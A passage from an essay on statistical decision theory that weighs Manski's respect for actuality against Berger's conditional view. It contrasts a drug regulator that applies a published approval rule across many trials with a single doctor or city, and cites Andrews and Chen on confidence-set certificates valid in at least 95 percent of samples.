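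Manski's respect for actuality seems to favour Berger, though. If a planner need not care about lists of options that nobody has offered, it is unclear why the planner should care about samples that did not occur. Manski noted in 2008 that his principle resembles the Bayesian one but is formally distinct.

The answer may depend on who is deciding. A drug regulator that publishes its approval rule in advance and applies it to hundreds of trials will get results close to the average over samples, and breaking the rule whenever a result looks odd would invite lobbying. A doctor or a city with one set of results has less reason to care about that average. Acting on a confidence set gives them a certificate for the policy they choose, and Andrews and Chen show that this certificate is valid in at least 95 percent of samples.
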